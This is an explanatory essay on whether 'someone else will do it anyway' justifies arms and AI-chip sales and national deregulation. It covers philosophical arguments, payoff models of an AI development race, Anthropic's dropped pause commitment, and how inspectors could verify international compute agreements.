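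A scrupulous seller might sell only when it was sure that the sale made no difference. Victims could not know this, because the sale would look the same to them as any other. Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* compares the seller to an employer who turns down a black applicant for a legitimate reason but still insults the applicant by behaving in a way that reasonably seems racist.

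This is a good objection to premise 2, but probably not a decisive one. The insult from an eleventh invitation is likely to be small compared with the injuries the weapons cause, and a large enough gain could outweigh the insult. Secret sales would not insult anyone. Christensen replies that the arms trade needs to be open for other reasons, such as exposing corruption, but accepts that an insult alone does not prove a sale is wrong.

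### Harms that many people share

The claim that one contribution is too small to matter needs a different answer. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The bandits later come to have moral doubts, so on their next raid each takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but no villager can notice the loss caused by any one bandit. Glover concludes that we should count a contribution too small to notice as a fraction of the total harm, not as zero.

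Parfit describes a grimmer version in which a thousand torturers each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. Together they cause severe pain, and Parfit thinks each torturer acts as wrongly as if he had tortured one victim by himself.

Parfit is more lenient about replacement. He holds that an act harms people only if they would have been better off without it, so a fully replaceable seller harms no one. But he adds that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, both act wrongly even though neither changes the outcome.

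Parfit's definition makes it difficult for critics of the arms trade to say the same about all the countries that are ready to arm a regime. The group that does harm together is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The regime could have prevented it alone by not using the weapons, so on a literal reading the group consists only of the regime and excludes the replaceable sellers. This reading does not excuse the two gunmen, because nobody else chose whether their bullets would kill.

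Parfit's view of the torturers is open to the objection that pain can't get worse without the victim noticing. Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, has a proof that avoids this dispute. A thousand people can each raise a hand, and each raised hand turns up a machine by one level. The machine causes a victim no discomfort at level 0 and horrible discomfort at level 1,000, but the victim can't tell neighbouring levels apart. Someone who claims that raising a hand is harmless, and therefore permissible, needs two premises:

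- No Threshold: No level is worse for the victim than the level just below it.
- Permissible: If only one person's well-being is at stake, and your act would leave that person no worse off whatever else happens, you may do it.

Elga compares two lotteries to show that these can't both be true. Each lottery draws one of 1,000 tickets at random, and the ticket determines the machine's level.

| Ticket drawn | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 999 | 1,000 |
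|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level in lottery A | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 998 | 999 |
| Level in lottery B | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 999 | 1,000 |

1. Whichever ticket comes up, lottery B puts the machine one level higher than lottery A. According to No Threshold, that is never worse for the victim.
2. According to Permissible, you may therefore choose B for the victim instead of A.
3. If you may choose B, then B can't be worse for the victim than A, because nothing else is at stake.
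4. But B is worse. Both lotteries give the same chance of every level from 1 to 999. The only difference is that A has a one-in-1,000 chance of no discomfort, where B has a one-in-1,000 chance of horrible discomfort.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so at least one of the two premises is false.

The proof doesn't refute the replacement argument. Permissible closely resembles premise 3 of that argument, but a seller who expects to be replaced can keep Permissible and reject No Threshold, which the replacement argument doesn't need. Elga also sets aside the claim that an act's chance of making a difference is too small to matter. The calculation with 90 percent replacement is a better answer to that claim.

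### Whether harmless acts can be wrong

Many people reject premise 3 because they think what we do ourselves matters in its own right. The best-known example comes from Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, and his small children suffer because his wife has to support the family. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the research will continue without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue it with more enthusiasm.

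A utilitarian, meaning a consequentialist who measures results by people's happiness, would say that George should obviously take the job because it would help his family and slow down the research. Williams thinks this answer is wrong. George's opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments he has built his life on. Williams argues that it would be absurd to expect him to drop it because another chemist's enthusiasm has changed the calculation. He calls that expectation an attack on George's integrity.

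But Williams doesn't think integrity always comes first. In his other example, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot 20 villagers. Their captain offers to free 19 of the villagers if Jim shoots one. Williams thinks Jim should probably accept, though he denies that this is obvious. He gives no rule for how much good it takes to override a commitment like George's.

Christensen discusses a variation by the philosopher Victor Tadros in which the soldiers intend to kill only one villager. If Jim kills him instead, they will give Jim some jellybeans that would otherwise go to waste. The villager is no worse off and Jim is slightly better off, but Tadros thinks Jim would surely act wrongly. If he is right, premise 3 is false.

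Jim gets his reward only if he kills the villager, while an arms dealer gets paid even if rebels destroy the weapons on the day they arrive. The dealer expects people to suffer but doesn't need them to. This probably makes selling arms less bad than killing for jellybeans, but the dealer still profits from the victims' misfortune. A funeral director does too, in a sense, but does so by helping the bereaved rather than the people who cause the suffering.

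### Clean hands at other people's expense

The best reply to all this is that refusing may be a form of self-regard. Glover discusses a principle he takes from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture: the lie may come into the world, but not through me. If George and Jim follow it to keep their consciences clean, George's children suffer and the weapons research goes faster, and 19 more people die in Jim's case.

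Glover compares this attitude to a story in *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman is in a lake of fire, and an angel tries to pull her out with an onion, the one thing she ever gave to a beggar. Other sinners grab hold of her to escape too. She kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks.

Williams anticipated the charge, which he called "self-indulgent squeamishness". He answered that it treats Jim's reluctance as just an unpleasant feeling, when Jim experiences it as a judgement that killing the villager would be wrong. Calling him squeamish doesn't show that the judgement is mistaken. Glover was only partly convinced, because moral feelings can be unreliable. An atheist with a strict upbringing may feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday morning, and is right to ignore the guilt. Glover also thought we confuse judging people with judging what they do.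 We can admire someone who can't bring himself to shoot a villager and still think he should have done it.

Glover therefore accepts the no-difference argument unless side effects change the verdict. At the end of his essay, he adds that it may sometimes be better not to say so in print, since people would misuse the argument.

The charge of self-indulgence is most convincing when a refusal hurts other people and achieves nothing. It works well against Jim and fairly well against George. It is much weaker against a company whose owners would mainly give up their own profit, or against anyone whose refusal has a 10 percent chance of preventing a disaster. Glover concedes that Solzhenitsyn's stand had effects in Russia that were well worth the risk, which makes it an awkward example for the critics.

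### When stepping aside makes things worse

George's older colleague was partly worried about what the keener chemist would do. Some philosophers call this the problem of worse actors. This worry is a stronger reason to stay than the no-difference argument, because the person who stays prevents harm. If the replacement would be much worse, staying might even be a duty.

The Canadian oil company Talisman faced a similar problem in Sudan, where it owned part of a business that helped fund a government fighting a brutal civil war. Human rights campaigners pressed it to leave, and in 2003 it sold its share to ONGC, an Indian state-owned company much less open to such pressure. The oil revenue continued, and Canada lost some of its influence over the Sudanese government.

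But almost any company can claim that its rivals are worse. One test is whether it behaves differently from them. George's taking the job helps because he would work slowly. If he worked hard, won promotions and collected bonuses for new weapons, he would be no better than the man he kept out. Another test is whether the company supports rules that would bind every seller, including itself. Such rules would solve the problem it says forces it to keep selling, so it is hard to believe a company that lobbies against them.

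There must also be some limit to what a worse replacement can justify. An officer should not lead a massacre even if his deputy would otherwise lead it, killing the same people and also burning down a barn.

### Harmless, permissible and profitable

People who argue that someone else will sell anyway often infer that selling is permissible because it does no extra harm, and then assume that the seller may keep the money. These conclusions need different premises.

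| Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Selling does no extra harm | A rival would supply equally good products, in the same quantity, as soon and as cheaply. The sale also has no harmful side effects, such as insulting victims or encouraging other sellers. |
| Selling is permissible | Either the sale does no extra harm and premise 3 is true, or its benefits justify the harm. In both cases, no stronger duty forbids taking part. |
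| The seller may keep the profit | Selling is permissible, and the seller owes none of the money to the people whom the buyer harms. |

Competition can be another reason for the second conclusion. Kavka argues that when rivals break moral rules, a company may sometimes do the same to avoid an unfair disadvantage, but he thinks the conditions for this are quite narrow.

Sellers seldom justify keeping the profit as well as making the sale. A sale may be harmless because refusing would achieve nothing, but that doesn't entitle the seller to the proceeds. Christensen suggests that Britain could have given a large share of its tear gas earnings to Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement, which would have moved money from an increasingly repressive government to its opponents. A company might refuse to sell on such terms, but if someone else really will sell anyway, nothing is lost when it stops.

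For some products, no arrangement of this kind would be enough. Christensen argues in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression* that if using a weapon is always wrong, then so is helping others use it and benefiting from that help. His main examples are nerve gas and land mines.

### Applying this to AI chips

Huang's claim that China will get its computing power anyway is a version of premise 1, but Huawei could replace far less than 90 percent of a large American sale in the first year or two. His claim that China already has enough chips is closer to the argument that one contribution is too small to matter. Elga's proof is a problem for anyone who uses that argument to conclude that every further shipment is harmless.

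Nvidia also can't easily compare itself to George, because George would do less for the weapons laboratory than the keen young chemist who would replace him. Nvidia's chips would do more for Chinese developers than Huawei's, so its position is closer to the replacement's.

The argument's strongest defence is that AI chips, unlike nerve gas, have mostly harmless uses. Selling them may be permissible because the benefits are large enough, and a seller who can show this doesn't need to argue that someone else would have sold them.

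## Safety rules at home and the race between developers

American opponents of AI regulation use much the same reasoning about their own country's developers. They argue that China won't slow down or add rules even if the United States does, so the United States should press ahead. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China, but the ban never became law. Senator Ted Cruz said the same month that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article that attacks this reasoning, gives both examples.

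Export policy concerns what a country gives its rival, while safety rules concern what its own developers do, so arguments about them need different evidence. A chip sale adds to China's computing power only if China couldn't have replaced the chips. A safety rule at home makes the United States lose its position only if the rule causes real delay and Chinese developers don't slow down too.

Someone whose main fear is a Chinese military lead can consistently favour strict export controls and light rules at home. According to Abiri, Washington has leaned this way, supporting chip controls while rejecting binding international limits on frontier models. Someone who worries mostly about accidents in American laboratories, and expects Chinese companies to use extra chips for ordinary commerce, could just as consistently want to sell the chips and regulate the laboratories.

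Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that strong chip controls and very good security might keep frontier development inside the United States for a while. Washington could then regulate it without worrying that foreign developers would overtake American ones. People who want strict rules at home therefore have an extra reason to support export controls.

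### A race in numbers

Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing and restraint, which here means testing each model thoroughly before building the next. If both make the same choice, each gets benefits worth 5. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 1.

Racing also risks an accident that would harm both countries equally, whoever caused it. The chance is zero if both show restraint, 20 percent if one races and 30 percent if both do. (The second racer adds less because the two use similar methods and would make some of the same mistakes.) If an accident would cost each country 10, the expected payoffs are as follows, with the American one first:

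| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 5, 5 | −1, 7 |
| United States races | 7, −1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 7 by racing and 5 by holding back too. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and −1 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 2, when both could have had 5 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

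Now raise the cost of an accident from 10 to 30 and change nothing else:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 5, 5 | −5, 3 |
| United States races | 3, −5 | −4, −4 |

If its rival shows restraint, a country now does better to show restraint too, with a payoff of 5 instead of 3 for racing. But if its rival races, it still does better to race, with a payoff of −4 instead of −5 for restraint. Both countries might therefore race only because each expects the other to.

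For any accident cost C, the gain from racing is

4 − 0.2C if the rival restrains

4 − 0.1C if the rival races

Racing is therefore always better when the cost is below 20, and restraint is always better when it is above 40. Between 20 and 40, the better choice depends on what the rival is likely to do.

In that middle range, the belief that competition cannot be stopped can become true because everyone acts on it. At a cost of 30, a government does better to hold back if there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Suppose officials in both countries put that chance at one in two, so both hold back. Their advisers then persuade them that the rival will never hold back, so they lower their estimate to one in ten and start to race. Each government sees the other racing and concludes that its advisers were right, although neither the technology nor anyone's interests have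 changed.

When the expected harm from an accident is below 20, changing expectations isn't enough, because each country would race even if it fully trusted the other not to. Some of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how likely an accident is and how bad it would be.

### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early formal model of the race, with teams of developers instead of countries. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability equal to its chosen s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between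 teams.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All of them choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team then cuts its safety by a small amount ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ.
- A disaster becomes more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. This costs ε/n.

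Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. With μ = 1 and the highest enmity, e = 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, the risk disappears.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team learns its own capability. The risk is also 67 percent if both teams learn each other's capability as well. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to take risks.

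These percentages aren't forecasts, because they come from a simplified model in which there is only one winner and one chance of disaster, and each increase in safety reduces speed by the same amount.

### Whether rules cost a country its lead

Abiri gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the belief that extra speed does more for national security than oversight does. He argues that it depends on three assumptions and rejects them all:

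- A burst of speed now produces a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow developers enough to affect the race.
- Being first adds more security than the missing safeguards take away.

He disputes the first by citing a public ranking in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The more careful tests of 2026 found a gap of several months, which also fits his view that leads are short.

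His evidence on the second assumption is weaker. Britain's financial regulator lets companies test new products under supervision, and Abiri reports that this cut the average time to authorization by 40 percent. American reviews of new drugs took a median of 26.6 months before a 1992 law reformed the process, and about 9.9 months in recent years. These examples show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, but not that it is faster than no regulation, which is the alternative AI companies have in mind.

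He is more convincing about China, which already regulates AI. Since 2023, developers of chatbots for the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment. The assessment delayed Baidu's Ernie Bot by about six months, although most leading models later passed within weeks. Beijing dropped a broader licensing requirement from its draft rules, partly to help its developers. So the claim that the rival will not regulate is at least partly false. But Baidu's delay shows that safety rules can slow a developer down.

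On the third assumption, Abiri argues that deregulation makes a country less safe over every period he considers. In the near term it exposes people to cyberattacks and disinformation. Later it makes biological weapons easier to build, and eventually it could lead companies to release systems that nobody can control. A country that wins the race by skipping precautions would face these dangers along with everyone else.

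The most serious objection Abiri considers is that safety research is public, so a country that slows down to do it falls behind while its rival can use the results without doing the work. The leader's advantages may compound, as Amodei also argues. Abiri replies that early rules on nuclear, chemical and biological technology gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. But one of his main examples, the Chemical Weapons Convention, binds nearly every country, so it is weak evidence about the effects of regulating alone.

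His evidence that rivals catch up quickly also counts against him, because if China is only months behind, an American pause would delay dangerous models by only a few months. The best answer is probably that Chinese developers catch up so fast partly by learning from American models, so an American slowdown would slow them too.

### Anthropic and the promise to pause

AI companies apply the same reasoning to one another. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress that regulating AI was important. By 2025 OpenAI was warning that regulation would weaken America's advantage over China, according to *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, an article by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI.

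Anthropic's strategy depends on a version of this argument. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI wasn't taking safety seriously enough. They reasoned that others would build frontier models anyway, so it was better to have careful developers among the leaders. According to Abiri, Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries with different values.

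That year Anthropic also published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training while competitors pressed ahead, according to Fortune (2026). The company said the change was a practical response to new political and competitive conditions, not a surrender to market pressure. The new policy commits it to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts.

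Kaplan's claim is stronger than the payoff tables support. When both sides race and an accident would mean a loss of 30, a side that stops alone does slightly worse, getting −5 instead of −4. But it also cuts the chance of an accident from 30 to 20 percent, which helps everyone. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if one of five equally careful teams drops out, the risk falls from 80 to 75 percent. Anthropic's best answer is that its departure would leave the race to less careful developers. That may be right, but outsiders can't easily check it.

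A promise to match rivals can keep standards high once they are high, but if every company waits for the others, standards can stay low.

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon build their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. It wanted AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, accused Anthropic of repeatedly warning of disaster only to "then race ahead anyway". In a post quoted by Outlook Business, he added, "you want the government to save us from... you".

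In the second table, a player can sensibly want both sides to stop and still refuse to stop alone, so the position Sacks mocks isn't contradictory. But a company can also call for joint action because it expects none to happen, and keep racing in the meantime.

Many of Anthropic's critics suspect something of the kind. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while quietly weakening its safety pledges, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the statement and released it the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that the center's announcement specifically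 criticized Anthropic for dropping its commitment to pause. The signatories include safety researchers such as Nate Soares and Geoffrey Irving, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants to build AI as fast as possible. They agree that Anthropic shouldn't exploit its safety record but disagree about how fast AI should be developed.

Anthropic generally answers its safety critics by saying that it has tried to create "a race to the top on safety". A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wanted to show that a careful developer could succeed commercially and to make companies compete on safety. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's policy, which is some evidence for this effect, though they might have done so anyway. By the same reasoning, dropping the promise to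 pause makes it easier for rivals to do without one.

### Agreements and what inspectors would have to check

An international agreement could lead the rival to stop. If an accident would mean a loss of 30, the agreement can hold as long as each side believes the other is more than one-third likely to comply. If the loss would be only 10, trust isn't enough, because a side gains 7 by racing alone and 5 when both hold back. The agreement then also needs a penalty greater than 2, or greater than 4 if inspectors catch only half of all violations.

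Scher and Thiergart describe three things that governments might need to verify.

Inspectors could check where AI chips are by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras. They could start almost immediately if governments let them in. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive but need better protection against tampering.

Inspectors would also need to check that nobody is using known chips for a forbidden training run. A data center could keep a record of what its chips do, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to check the record. The inspectors don't have to account for every hour. A data center with 10,000 H100s, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, can do roughly 10²⁵ operations a month. If the agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations and inspectors can account for 90 percent of the chips' time, the operator would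 need more than eight years to break the rule with the remaining 10 percent. But a hundred such data centers, each using its remaining 10 percent, could together break the rule in a month, and developers are getting better at spreading training across many sites.

One possible solution is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the words that a finished model produces, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in training. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

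Governments may also want to test each other's models. They would have to confirm that the model they test is the one in use, without stealing it. Special hardware could help, but existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state. Tests that reliably measure whether a model is dangerous don't exist yet. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, tests that reveal how close a rival is could make the race more dangerous. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that a developer is taking precautions without disclosing how capable its models are.

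Most of these methods need years of research. Scher and Thiergart still think governments could verify many agreements very soon if they had to, because inspectors with enough access can often substitute for missing technology. Political will is therefore harder to secure than a way to verify compliance.

### Proposals and governments' positions

Several proposals use chips to enforce an agreement. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would monitor each country's rules for frontier models. Only countries with approved rules could import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies might also train frontier models in a joint project. In the racing model, this would mean fewer teams and less enmity.

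Belfield's plan would turn export controls from a ban into an incentive, since a country could get chips by accepting inspection. The incentive depends on countries being unable to get good enough chips elsewhere, so China and its partners would have much less reason to join if Huawei could supply them. Anyone who wants such an agreement should therefore worry about how quickly Chinese chipmakers catch up, whether they think sales or restrictions would slow that progress.

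*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to stop training above a set amount of computing. It would combine limits built into the chips, a worldwide chip registry, and controls on exports and production. The limit would have to fall as training methods improved. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability fourfold each year, as Amodei guessed, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 6 × 10²⁴ after two years to block models of the same ability. The paper proposes that experts revise the limit regularly.

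Countries including the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but Abiri points out that its only firm commitment is to meet again. China supports general principles but opposes any framework that might contain its progress.

Britain hopes to get further when it chairs the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

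- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

None of the four limits how large a model a developer may train or how fast it may move. That might make them easier for the United States and China to accept, but most of the race would continue. Inspectors could check whether developers report incidents and admit outside experts, but they couldn't yet confirm that people will stay in control of more powerful systems. Britain's own AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on such systems, according to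 The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham wants an international agreement before Britain passes its own AI law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home. If the United States and China took the same approach, each would wait for the other before regulating at home.
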